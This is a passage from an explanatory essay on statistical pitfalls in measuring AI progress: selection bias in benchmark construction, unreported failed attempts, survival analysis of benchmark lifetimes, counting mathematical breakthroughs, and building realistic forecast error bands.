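Part of the reason is *regression to the mean*. Cases selected for their extreme results usually give less extreme results the next time, because luck contributed to the first ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It gets about 100 wrong, and the authors make a test out of those 100. The model scored 0% on them the first time, but if it takes the test the next day, it will score about 90%. If the model instead always answered the same 900 questions correctly and always missed the other 100, it would score 0% again. Real tests fall somewhere between these two cases.

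Google's Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, consists of 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. To choose the questions from which they developed the exam, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) tried each candidate four times on each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in May and June 2026. They kept a candidate only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. In the published results, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try.

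One wrong answer in 20 is weak evidence that a question is difficult, so these results don't establish that AI went from failing these questions to nearly mastering them in half a year. If every model had a 98% chance on every question, then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, of the candidate questions would produce at least one error. Those questions would average 1.2 errors each, a success rate of 94%. The same models would then score 98% on the finished exam without having improved.

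A second test removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of lasting differences between models. Suppose two models each always fail a tenth of everyday questions, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made from the first model's failures, the first will always score 0% and the second about 90%, although neither is better overall. A new model with different weak spots from its predecessor can therefore look like a huge advance.

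Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 graduate-level questions from nearly 1,000 experts, used a stricter rule. Its organizers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that an AI answered correctly. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that this is why the first scores, in early 2025, were so low. Google's Gemini 3 later scored 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Luck is less likely to explain this rise, since a model that lacks the knowledge for a graduate-level question will usually fail it again. Most of the rise is probably real, but the scores alone can't show how much came from new models not sharing the old models' weak spots.

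Testers stop using a benchmark once it saturates. The record then contains the steep part of each test's curve and little of the flat part at the top, which makes progress look faster and more complete than it was. On Humanity's First Exam, the five models that scored 96% to 98% on a single try averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. A record that stopped at 98% would not show this remaining weakness. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google is already collecting new failures through a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still fail.

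Ease of scoring also influences which tasks enter the record. METR's time-horizon tasks need clear success criteria that a computer can check, and METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead. This selection affects the level of the trend more clearly than its slope. When METR examined nine benchmarks in 2025, from scientific reasoning to robotics and self-driving, horizons grew at rates generally similar to the seven-month doubling in its original software tasks. However, those benchmarks were also limited to tasks their creators could score, so they may share the same bias.

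### Feats without a denominator

Companies announce it when their AI solves a famous problem, but usually say nothing when it tries and fails. Kelly and colleagues open their paper with several recent successes, including gold-medal performance at the world finals of a student programming contest and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Like most lists of this kind, theirs omits the number of other problems on which the same systems failed.

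For some purposes, it doesn't matter if failed attempts are left out of the record. A correct proof shows that an AI system could find it, however many failures came before. But we need to know the number of attempts to estimate how reliable AI is, or whether it is improving. Suppose that companies make 200 attempts at hard problems in one year and succeed in 5% of them. The next year they make 1,000 attempts and succeed in 2%. The public hears of 10 successes and then 20, and may conclude that AI has become twice as good, although the success rate has fallen by more than half. The rate alone could also mislead, since companies might have moved on to harder problems.

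More attempts also bring forward the date of the first success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

When the success rate per attempt, *p*, is small, a company that makes ten times as many attempts has about the same chance of a first success at a tenth of the success rate. If *p* doubles every four months, that company can expect its first success 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, earlier.

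Humanity's First Exam shows how much scores depend on what counts as success. The five best models scored 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough, but 85.8% when success had to be consistent. A list of achievements also counts a single success, out of an unknown number of tries.

Lists of AI failures have the opposite bias. Kelly and colleagues first collected widely shared social media posts in which new models made elementary mistakes, and they required every question to have "shock value". People share screenshots of a frontier model miscounting mugs, but rarely of the many times it counts correctly. Someone who follows such posts may underestimate AI as badly as someone who reads only announcements overestimates it.

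METR's human times also leave out failed attempts, but ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that this hardly affects the doubling time.

### Remedies

Giving every model the same list of tasks prevents changes in the test from looking like changes in AI. But no list can stay useful for long at the current pace of AI progress, and once the questions are public, the answers may end up in training data. Kelly and colleagues limited that risk by publishing only about a fifth of their prompts. A tester who has to replace a list can run the old and new versions on the same models, as METR did in January, if the old models are still available. Benchmark authors could also keep a random sample of the questions they would otherwise reject. If scores rise much faster on the selected questions than on the random ones, the selection probably explains the difference.

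Using a series of named releases avoids choosing models by their scores, especially if the analyst fixes the rule before seeing the results. But it leaves fewer data points, and a company can keep a disappointing model out of the series by giving it a minor name.

Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards permanently publish every submitted result and limit each developer to a stated number of private versions, such as three at a time. A developer could still compare 50 versions on ArenaHard, whose results have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's, and submit only the best one. These rules would nonetheless be an improvement, because the published score would come from new votes. Luck on ArenaHard would therefore not raise that score, though tuning a model to the leaderboard's users would.

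Registering attempts in advance could supply a number that records of achievements lack, which is how many attempts were made. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they start, so that others can notice when a result never appears. An AI company could similarly register a list of open problems, with a budget and a deadline, and report on all of them. However, it is hard to decide what counts as an attempt when a team of agents may try thousands of approaches overnight. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their failures secret, and a voluntary register would attract mainly companies that expect to do well.

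Where better records don't exist, analysts can model the selection statistically. One simple method shrinks each score toward the trend in proportion to its error:

estimated distance from trend = measured distance × real variance / (real variance + error variance).

In the seven-model fit, the total variance was 0.92, of which measurement error contributed about 0.26. The share not due to measurement error is therefore about 0.72, so a model that scores one doubling above the trend probably has a true ability about 0.7 doublings above it. The calculation should include every model with a score, because a line fitted to record-setting models alone is already too high.

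Correcting for the best of *N* results requires knowing *N*. On Chatbot Arena, an analyst who knows that a company tried 27 equally good versions can subtract 21 points. If the company might have tried between one and 50 versions, the right correction could be between zero and 24 points.

A similar approach works for models that are too strong for a test. Instead of leaving such a model out, the analyst records its horizon as "above 16 hours", for example, and the fitting procedure uses the probability that the horizon exceeds that limit. This requires enough testing to establish the limit, so it can't help with models that no outsider has measured.

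## What can the dates of achievements and saturated benchmarks show?

A time horizon of "above 16 hours" is a *censored* observation, meaning the analyst knows only that the true value lies beyond a limit. Censoring matters even more when the only data are dates, such as the month when AI mastered a benchmark or solved a famous mathematical problem. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a trial ends while many patients are still alive, and the methods they use, called *survival analysis*, also work for benchmarks.

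### How long a benchmark lasts

Benchmarks saturate gradually, so measuring a benchmark's lifetime requires a definite end point. A simple rule is to count from the benchmark's publication to the first score above a stated level. The table below sets that level at 85% and counts scores from any model using any method.

| Benchmark | Published | First score of 85% or more | Lifetime in months |
|---|---|---|---|
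| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | September 2020 | March 2023 | 30 |
| MATH (competition problems) | March 2021 | April 2024 | 37 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | July 2021 | March 2023 | 20 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | October 2021 | November 2022 | 13 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | November 2023 | December 2024 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | August 2024 | April 2026 | 20 |
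| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | November 2024 | September 2026 | 22 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 48% in February 2026 | over 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | September 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | over 7 |
| FrontierMath Erdős (open problems) | August 2026 | 25% in October 2026 | over 2 |

The last three benchmarks are *right-censored*. They had not reached 85% by the date shown, so their lifetimes are longer than the number in the last column by an unknown amount. An analyst who leaves them out, or treats them as solved on the date of their latest score, will tend to underestimate how long benchmarks last.

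Many of the other lifetimes are *interval-censored*, because nobody tests models every day. The best MATH score was 84.3% in August 2023, and the next record listed by OpenCodePapers, a site that collects benchmark results, was 87.9% in April 2024. AI could have passed 85% at any time in between, so the lifetime was between 29 and 37 months. The table uses the later date. Gaps like this used to be common. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found that only half of the 1,318 language benchmarks with at least one reported result had results from three or more dates.

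FrontierMath's date has another weakness, which is that the test changed. Models solved under 2% of its problems at launch, according to Epoch AI, and Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts puts the best score at 94% by September. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after that month come from different versions of the test.

Let *S*(*t*) be the probability that a benchmark lasts longer than *t* months. An analyst can use the incomplete lifetimes by asking how probable each observation is:

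- a benchmark still unsolved after *c* months has probability *S*(*c*);
- a benchmark solved between months *l* and *u* has probability *S*(*l*) − *S*(*u*).

The best estimate of *S* is the curve that makes the whole set of observations most probable. If the analyst treats the solution dates as exact, this gives the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*) over all ages *i* up to *t*.

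Here *nᵢ* is the number of benchmarks still unsolved and under observation just before age *i*, and *dᵢ* is the number solved at that age. An unsolved benchmark counts in *nᵢ* only until observation of it ends.

In the table, eight benchmarks have a record of at least 13 months, and AI solved two of them at that age, so *S* falls to 6/8, or 0.75. Humanity's Last Exam then drops out, which leaves five. AI solved two of those at 20 months:

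*S*(20) = 0.75 × 3/5 = 0.45.

The curve falls to 0.30 at 22 months, 0.15 at 30 and zero at 37. It first drops below one half at 20 months, which is the estimated median lifetime. This estimate is rough because there are so few benchmarks. The usual formula gives *S*(20) a standard error of 0.19, so the share of benchmarks that last longer than 20 months could be anywhere from about 8% to 82%. Choosing ten well-known benchmarks adds further error, which the formula does not measure.

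Live in the Future, a website, puts the median lifetime of benchmarks launched after 2020 at about two years. It concludes that a benchmark introduced in January 2026 will stop distinguishing the top models by early 2028. A median can't support that conclusion for any particular benchmark, since half of benchmarks last longer. The forecast also assumes that lifetimes aren't changing, while many people believe they are getting shorter.

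### Why solved benchmarks seem to last less and less

That belief often comes from charts of solved benchmarks, and such charts show shrinking lifetimes even when nothing has changed. Suppose that every benchmark lasts one, two or three years with equal chance, whenever it comes out. An analyst looks up all the solved ones today:

| Published | Lifetimes of those solved so far | Average lifetime of the solved ones | Share of all benchmarks solved within a year |
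|---|---|---|---|
| Four years ago | 1, 2 and 3 years | 2 years | 1/3 |
| Two years ago | 1 and 2 years | 1.5 years | 1/3 |
| One year ago | 1 year | 1 year | 1/3 |

The list of saturated benchmarks understates the lifetimes of recent ones, so the average lifetime may not have halved as it appears to. A benchmark published a year ago can be on the list only if it lasted no more than a year, so the slower ones are missing. Statisticians call this *right truncation*. It distorts the estimate more than right censoring does, because truncated benchmarks are missing from the data entirely.

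The simplest correction is to list every benchmark, solved or not, and compare them over the same length of time. The apparent acceleration disappears in the last column, which uses this method. The Kaplan–Meier estimate also works if the list includes the unsolved benchmarks.

If only the solved ones are available, an analyst can still allow for how long each had to be solved. With *F*(*t*) as the probability that a benchmark lasts at most *t* years, a benchmark of age *a* that is on the list had lifetime *t* with probability

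P(lifetime = *t*) / *F*(*a*).

The calculation starts from the longest lifetime. Take three benchmarks from each row, one with each lifetime. Only those published four years ago were old enough to show a three-year lifetime, and two of these three lasted two years or less, which gives 2/3. Among benchmarks at least two years old, the list includes four that lasted two years or less, and two of the four lasted one year, which gives 1/2. Multiplying gives

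*F*(1) = 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3,

which is correct, whereas simply counting the list would give 3/6. The method can't say anything about benchmarks that last longer than the oldest one has existed.

The ten real benchmarks show the same pattern. The four solved ones from 2020 and 2021 lasted 25 months on average, and the three from 2023 and 2024 lasted 18. That is a fall of more than a quarter, but the averages exclude any benchmark that has not been solved yet. If FrontierMath, released in November 2024, had lasted 37 months, as MATH did, it would not be included until December 2027. Within 24 months of release, AI solved two of the four older benchmarks and all three newer ones. If lifetimes had not changed, all three newer benchmarks would be among the five solved that quickly 29% of the time by chance. These data are therefore compatible with shorter lifetimes but provide hardly any evidence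 of them.

### Sixty benchmarks, solved or not

A larger comparison avoids right truncation because it includes benchmarks that haven't saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 saturated. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

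This small difference is surprising if benchmarks saturate at a steady rate. For 54.5% to be saturated after at least 60 months, the rate can be at most

−ln(1 − 0.545) / 60 = 0.013 per month,

and at that rate no more than 27% would be saturated within 24 months. The observed 42.9% suggests that newer benchmarks wear out faster. But the same flat pattern would appear if some benchmarks saturate quickly and others hardly ever do, with no change over time. Akhtar and colleagues found that several tests written by experts, including the ARC-AGI puzzles, had stayed useful for years.

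The way the study selected benchmarks could also make the pattern look flatter. It included most of them because they appeared in at least five developers' reports. Companies tend to stop reporting a test once it no longer separates their models, so an old benchmark that was still popular enough to qualify may have stayed useful for an unusually long time.

The definition of saturation matters too. Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

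saturation index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²),

where SE is the standard error of the difference. They count a benchmark as saturated when the index is at least 0.7. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate SE as if a test with *n* questions had only √*n*. For a 2,500-question test with scores of 90% and 88%, this gives an index of 0.90, which is very high saturation. Using all 2,500 questions gives 0.006, which is very low. When the researchers made this change for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same one of five categories.

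An index based on the gap between models can also fall again if a new model pulls far ahead of the others, which makes a saturated benchmark useful again. Survival analysis, however, assumes that each lifetime ends only once. Dated scores for all 60 benchmarks would be more useful for estimating lifetimes than one snapshot of each.

### Is the rate of achievements rising?

Headline achievements have no lifetimes, but analysts can count them. The standard model is the *Poisson process*, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate *λ*. The probability of exactly *k* events in a period of length *t* is

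P(*k*) = e^(−*λt*) · (*λt*)^*k* / *k*!.

Yearly counts of major results vary a lot by chance. If AI produces four a year on average, it will produce eight or more in about 5% of years.

To test for a rising rate, the analyst can use the fact that under a constant rate, events scatter evenly over the period. Their average date should then be near the middle. If *n* events occur in a period of length *T* and their average time is *t̄*, the *Laplace test* calculates

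*z* = (*t̄* − *T*/2) / (*T* / √(12*n*)).

A value above 1.64 would occur only about 5% of the time if the rate were constant.

A trend inferred from announcements of AI solutions to open mathematical problems depends heavily on what counts as an event. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed on 19 July. OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August and 372 on 6 October. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits it to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models.

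Counting these as five announcements between 1 January and 2 December gives *z* = 1.5, which is not quite significant. Starting the period at the first announcement and counting the other four gives *z* = 0.6. Counting them as 385 separate results would produce an enormous rise, because nearly all of them fall on one day in October. But the test assumes independent events, and 372 results from one model are closer to one event.

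A public database compiled by the mathematician Thomas Bloom gives a more complete count. It lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems) tracks how many the database marks as resolved each month, by people or by AI. From October 2025 to September 2026, the numbers were 28, 3, 21, 28, 8, 8, 22, 19, 3, 12, 5 and 14.

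The total is 171. If each is placed at the middle of its month, the average date is 5.2 months into the year, compared with 6 for a steady rate, which gives *z* = −3.1. This would be strong evidence that progress slowed down if the monthly counts followed a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. But the counts have an average of 14 and a variance of 84, about six times as large, because volunteers update the database in batches. Dividing *z* by the square root of that ratio gives −1.3, which is not significant.

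The database can also miss the biggest changes. By 17 October, it listed no new resolutions for that month, although OpenAI had released solutions to many Erdős problems on the 6th. Earlier entries often involved little new mathematics. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding solutions that people had already published.

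### A list fixed in advance

The number of unresolved Erdős problems is no better as a measure of progress. On 17 October 2026, the database had 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved, according to Willems. The number unresolved had risen from 640 to 645 since September 2025 because people kept adding new problems.

A fixed list of problems avoids right truncation because unsolved problems stay on the list. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses a fixed list of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. All 68 entered the study at the same time. A solution must be a proof or disproof in Lean, so a computer can check it.

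The table compares this list with other counts of AI attempts on open problems.

| Problems | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős statements in Lean, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Conjectures about number sequences, May 2026 | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's ten advances, August 2026 | not disclosed | 10 | unknown |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each by GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
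| OpenAI's October 2026 release | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, solved by anyone by 29 October 2026 | 68 | 17 | 25% |

The May results come from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* by Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), who ran one AI agent on every problem in each list. Even with a complete list, the number of solved problems depends on how they are counted. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine solved Erdős statements belong to only seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four.

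OpenAI's August announcement, by contrast, presented "a selection of ten results" without the number of attempts. In October OpenAI did give a number. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI classed 63% of the results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs. The overall rate of 9% was well below the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the problems were different, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the model got worse.

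For the same reason, the last column of the table can't be read as a trend. The two rows for FrontierMath Erdős are comparable, since they cover the same 68 conjectures. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within the official budget of $300 per problem, and three more in extra attempts. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved, many of them by OpenAI's October release. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark existed. The jump is good evidence that AI became much better at such problems within months, but weak evidence about the rate of improvement, because so many of the solutions came from a single release.

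A fixed list also allows a fair comparison between models. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while the four other models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Luck is an unlikely explanation for this difference, because Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four, and each of the other models failed at both. Without the repeated attempts, a difference of two problems could easily be luck.

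### What a date leaves out

A count of solved problems gives each one the same weight, however important it is. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. No one had previously excluded zeros from a strip of fixed width. The full Riemann hypothesis was settled a little over six weeks later. Each result counts as one event, as does the solution of an Erdős problem that hardly anyone had tried. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by The Decoder, warns that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and that a problem open for 50 years may never have had serious attention. Epoch AI therefore works with mathematicians to sort its other collection of unsolved problems, described in *About FrontierMath*, into tiers of significance. The tiers give a rough scale,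 but they depend on opinion and may change once people understand a solution.

The date of a solution also does not show how much it cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average October result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The result on the zeta function came from a different procedure, and OpenAI has not said how much it cost. Epoch AI's five solutions cost more than $220,000 across all attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. One of the extra solutions disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931. Astra succeeded in two of four attempts, at $405 and $1,384. A cluster of early dates may therefore reflect a larger budget as well as a better model.

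A date also doesn't show how widely an ability applies. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that one new insight could solve all seven, in which case seven dates close together would mark one advance. The content of the solutions is better evidence of breadth. OpenAI's October results cover most areas of mathematics, and only 21% are counterexamples, so the model's success was not limited to searching for exceptions. All these lists still test whether AI can answer questions people have posed, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

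The date of a solution shows only that AI could find it by then. An older model might have succeeded if someone had tried it. Researchers can check by giving older models the same problem and budget, provided that the models' training data ends before the solution appeared. Repeated attempts would help, because a single failure could be bad luck, and even Astra solved two of its five problems only once in three tries.

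## How wide should the error band on a forecast be?

The band that statistical software draws around a trend line is usually too narrow for a forecast. It is normally a *confidence band*, which shows how far the fitted line may be from the true line. A forecaster needs a *prediction interval*, which should contain a new observation with a stated probability, such as 95%.

The 13 record-setting reasoning models on Epoch AI's index, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, show the difference. A line through their scores rises by 14.2 points a year and reaches 176.1 on 9 June 2027. The scores scatter around it by *s* = 1.16 points. At date *x*, the two standard errors are

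line: *s* · √(1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²)

new model: *s* · √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²).

For June 2027, these give 95% intervals of ±2.5 points for the line and ±3.6 points for a new model. More data would shrink the first interval toward zero, but the second would remain at least as wide as the scatter of individual models around the line.

### What the confidence band leaves out

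The extra 1 under the square root covers only the first of five sources of error:

- **Scatter of new points.** The next record may be unusually good or bad for its date.
- **Error in the slope.** The confidence band includes some of this, but only on the assumption that the models' deviations from the line are independent.
- **The choice of curve.** Both formulas assume that the trend really is a straight line.
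- **Future breaks.** Extrapolation "cannot predict discontinuities", whether breakthroughs or plateaus, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts it.
- **Drift in the measure.** Testers revise their tasks and scores. METR's original chart ended in May 2026, according to Fithian, so nobody can check a forecast of what it would have shown in December.

The blog post *Five different sources of error* (2016) lists similar sources for time series in general, and notes that standard prediction intervals typically include only the random scatter. The statistician Rob Hyndman reports in *Prediction intervals too narrow* that intervals meant to contain 95% of later values contained only 71% to 87%. One general reason for intervals being too narrow, according to Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998), is that models often predict new data less accurately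 than their fit to old data suggests.

Published AI forecasts have the same weakness. Ho and colleagues forecast a time horizon of 2.6 to 30 weeks for October 2028, a range that spans a factor of 11.5. Their trend rises by 0.45 to 0.67 capability units a year, and over three years that uncertainty about the slope alone would produce a factor of 11.4. The published range therefore makes almost no allowance for a break in the trend, a different curve, or an error in converting capability into weeks.

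### A trend that wanders

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a model with wider bands to forecast the costs of technologies such as solar panels and computer memory. In their *random walk with drift*, the logarithm of cost, *y*, changes each year by a constant drift *μ* plus a random shock *n* with variance *σ*²:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

Each shock stays in the level permanently. If a factory finds a cheaper process this year, next year's costs start from the lower level.

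Suppose the analyst has observed *m* yearly changes, which takes *m* + 1 yearly values. The estimated drift, *μ̂*, is the average change. The forecast for *τ* years ahead starts at the latest value and adds *τμ̂*, so its error is

error = *τ*(*μ* − *μ̂*) + the sum of the next *τ* shocks.

An average of *m* changes has variance *σ*²/*m*, so the first part has variance *τ*²*σ*²/*m*. The second part has variance *τσ*². The two parts are independent, because one depends on past shocks and the other on future ones, so their variances add up:

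error variance = *σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

With *m* = 3, the forecast variance is 1.33*σ*² at one year and 3*σ*² + 3*σ*² = 6*σ*² at three years, when half of it comes from not knowing the drift.

The analyst must also estimate *σ*, so the 95% band again uses the *t* multiplier, now with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. With only three changes (*m* = 3), the multiplier is 4.30 and the band three years ahead is ±10.5 times the estimated *σ*, which is too wide to be useful. The expected squared error, measured in units of that estimate, is infinite when *m* is 3.

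### Uneven gaps between releases

AI companies don't release one model a year, but the random walk adapts easily to irregular dates. Over a gap of *Δ* years, the expected change is *μΔ* and the shock has variance *σ*²*Δ*. If the record covers *T* years and contains *k* gaps, then

drift = (last score − first score) / *T*

*σ*² = Σ (change − drift · *Δ*)² / *Δ*, divided by *k* − 1

error variance = *σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*T*).

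The 13 ECI scores cover 1.74 years and give a drift of 14.9 points a year, with a *σ* of 4.6 points for a one-year period. The forecast for June 2027 is 177.3, with an error variance of 21.2 × (1 + 1/1.74) = 33.3. The 95% interval is ±12.7 points, three and a half times as wide as the interval from the straight line.

Elapsed time matters more here than the number of models. Twice as many releases in the same 21 months would improve the estimate of *σ*, but the drift estimate would still depend only on the first and last scores. A random walk is also only an approximation for record scores, which can't go down.

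### How the random walk did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their model by *hindcasting*, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. The main reason seems to be that shocks tended to continue into the following year.

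To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replaced the shock *n*ₜ with *v*ₜ + *θv*ₜ₋₁, where *v*ₜ is the new shock and *θ* is the share of the previous one that carries over. A *θ* of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. This value makes the band about 1.4 times as wide for long forecasts. But they chose 0.63 to fit the errors, and the average of the estimates from individual technologies was only about 0.25.

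The test may also make the model look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept those whose costs had clearly fallen over the full record. This excluded nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. On the other hand, the measured errors do include the effect of obvious breaks in some of the remaining records.

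Adding a cause of progress to the model doesn't necessarily narrow the error band. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) predicted the costs of 51 products and technologies from cumulative production instead of the date. This worked about as well as predicting from the date, because production mostly grew at a steady exponential rate and so added little information. Training compute for frontier AI has also grown fairly steadily, by a factor of four to six a year since 2010, so forecasting from compute may help little while that continues. The production forecasts also took future production as known, whereas someone forecasting AI progress would have to predict future compute, which adds another source of error.

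### Why a fixed trend line gives narrower bands

Fitting a line assumes that deviations are temporary, so if a model scores two points above the line, the forecast for the next model is still close to the line. In a random walk, those two points raise every later forecast. Nau's *Notes on the random walk model* explains that the random walk's error band grows with the square root of time if we ignore error in the drift, so the band is twice as wide after four years as after one. A trend line's band widens much more slowly.

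Choosing the wrong model can make the error band much too narrow or much too wide. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, simulated series of 100 observations. The reported standard error of the slope was 12 times too small when they fitted a trend line to a random walk, and 10 times too large when they fitted a random walk to data scattered around a fixed line. The factor of 12 grows with the square root of the number of observations, so with 13 observations it would be about 4.

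AI scores probably contain both kinds of deviation. In the ECI record, larger-than-expected gains mostly alternate with smaller-than-expected ones, as temporary errors would make them do. The 16-day gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 contributes almost a third of the estimate of *σ*², although ordinary measurement error could explain the unexpected part of the gain between those two models.

### State-space models and Gaussian processes

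A *state-space model* separates the two kinds of deviation. It describes a hidden level of capability that follows a random walk with drift, and treats each score as that level plus a temporary error with variance *r*². A procedure called the *Kalman filter* takes the models in order. It predicts the level at each release date, then moves its estimate towards the new score by the fraction

*P* / (*P* + *r*²),

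where *P* is the variance of the prediction. After a long gap *P* is larger, so the new score counts for more.

Fitted to the 13 ECI scores, this model gives lasting shocks of about 1.8 points over a year and temporary errors of about 0.9 points. It forecasts a score of 177.2 ± 6.0 for June 2027. The model handles gaps and noise sensibly, but the 13 scores hardly determine how much of the scatter is lasting, so they can't establish how wide the band should be. The scores are only 1.7 times as probable under this model as under a straight line with no lasting shocks, and 5.8 times as probable as under a pure random walk.

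In November 2026, five months after the last of these scores, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. That is above the upper limits of the line's interval (171.0) and the state-space model's (172.7) for that date, but below the random walk's (176.0). Drift in the measure may explain part of the miss.

A *Gaussian process* describes the whole trend at once. It treats the values at any set of dates as jointly normal, and a formula called the *kernel* sets how strongly two dates are correlated. A common choice is

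correlation = exp(−*d*² / 2*ℓ*²),

where *d* is the time between the dates and *ℓ* is the *length scale*. Irregular dates cause no difficulty, because the formula needs only the time between them. The random walk is itself a Gaussian process with a different kernel.

With a dozen points, the main benefit is a smooth curve that can bend without the analyst choosing its formula. But the forecast depends heavily on the length scale, *ℓ*. Today's deviation from the underlying trend has a correlation of 0.14 with the deviation a year from now if *ℓ* is six months, and 0.88 if it is two years. A record of less than two years contains little evidence about which value is right.

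### Averaging over several curves

The choice of curve is a source of error that an analyst can partly measure, by forecasting with several curves and combining the results. If curve *k* has weight *w*ₖ, forecast *f*ₖ and error variance *V*ₖ, and *f̄* is the weighted average forecast, then

total variance = Σ *w*ₖ*V*ₖ + Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f̄*)².

The second sum is the disagreement between the curves, which a band from any single curve omits.

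For example, two of the four models fitted earlier to 17 ECI scores predicted a score of about 157 for June 2026, and the other two predicted about 163. Weights proportional to exp(−BIC/2) give 8% to the straight line, 45% to the change of slope, 27% to the jump and 20% to the quadratic. The weighted average forecast is 160.8, and disagreement among the models alone contributes a standard deviation of 3.0 points, nearly as much as the scatter of scores around the change-of-slope line. None of the models predicts a score close to 160.8, so the analyst should publish the range of the combined forecasts as well as their average.

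Short records also make the weights given to different curves unreliable. Korenblit, a data-science student, compared trend shapes on METR's data with a method that chooses weights by predictive accuracy. A line with a bend in early 2024 received 64% of the weight, although Korenblit noted that it and the straight line fitted almost equally well. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves also ended in near-ties. Giving a few plausible curves equal weight is often reasonable.

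A more cautious method is to publish the widest range that any curve gives, but *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* warns that one bad model can then make the whole band useless. Neither method accounts for a curve that nobody included.

### Borrowing from other technologies

An analyst with little data can also use a *prior*, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity based on other evidence. Past technologies are most useful as a guide to *σ*, which short records estimate badly. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also more erratic:

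*σ* ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement,

with both measured in natural logarithms. METR's horizons grew by 1.67 log units a year from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, which gives a *σ* of 1.29. The seven METR models used earlier give 1.06 on their own. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the fastest technology in the study, DNA sequencing, improved at only half that rate. No similar comparison exists for the ECI, whose points aren't logarithms of anything.

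A prior for the growth rate itself is more dangerous. With normal distributions, its share of the final estimate is

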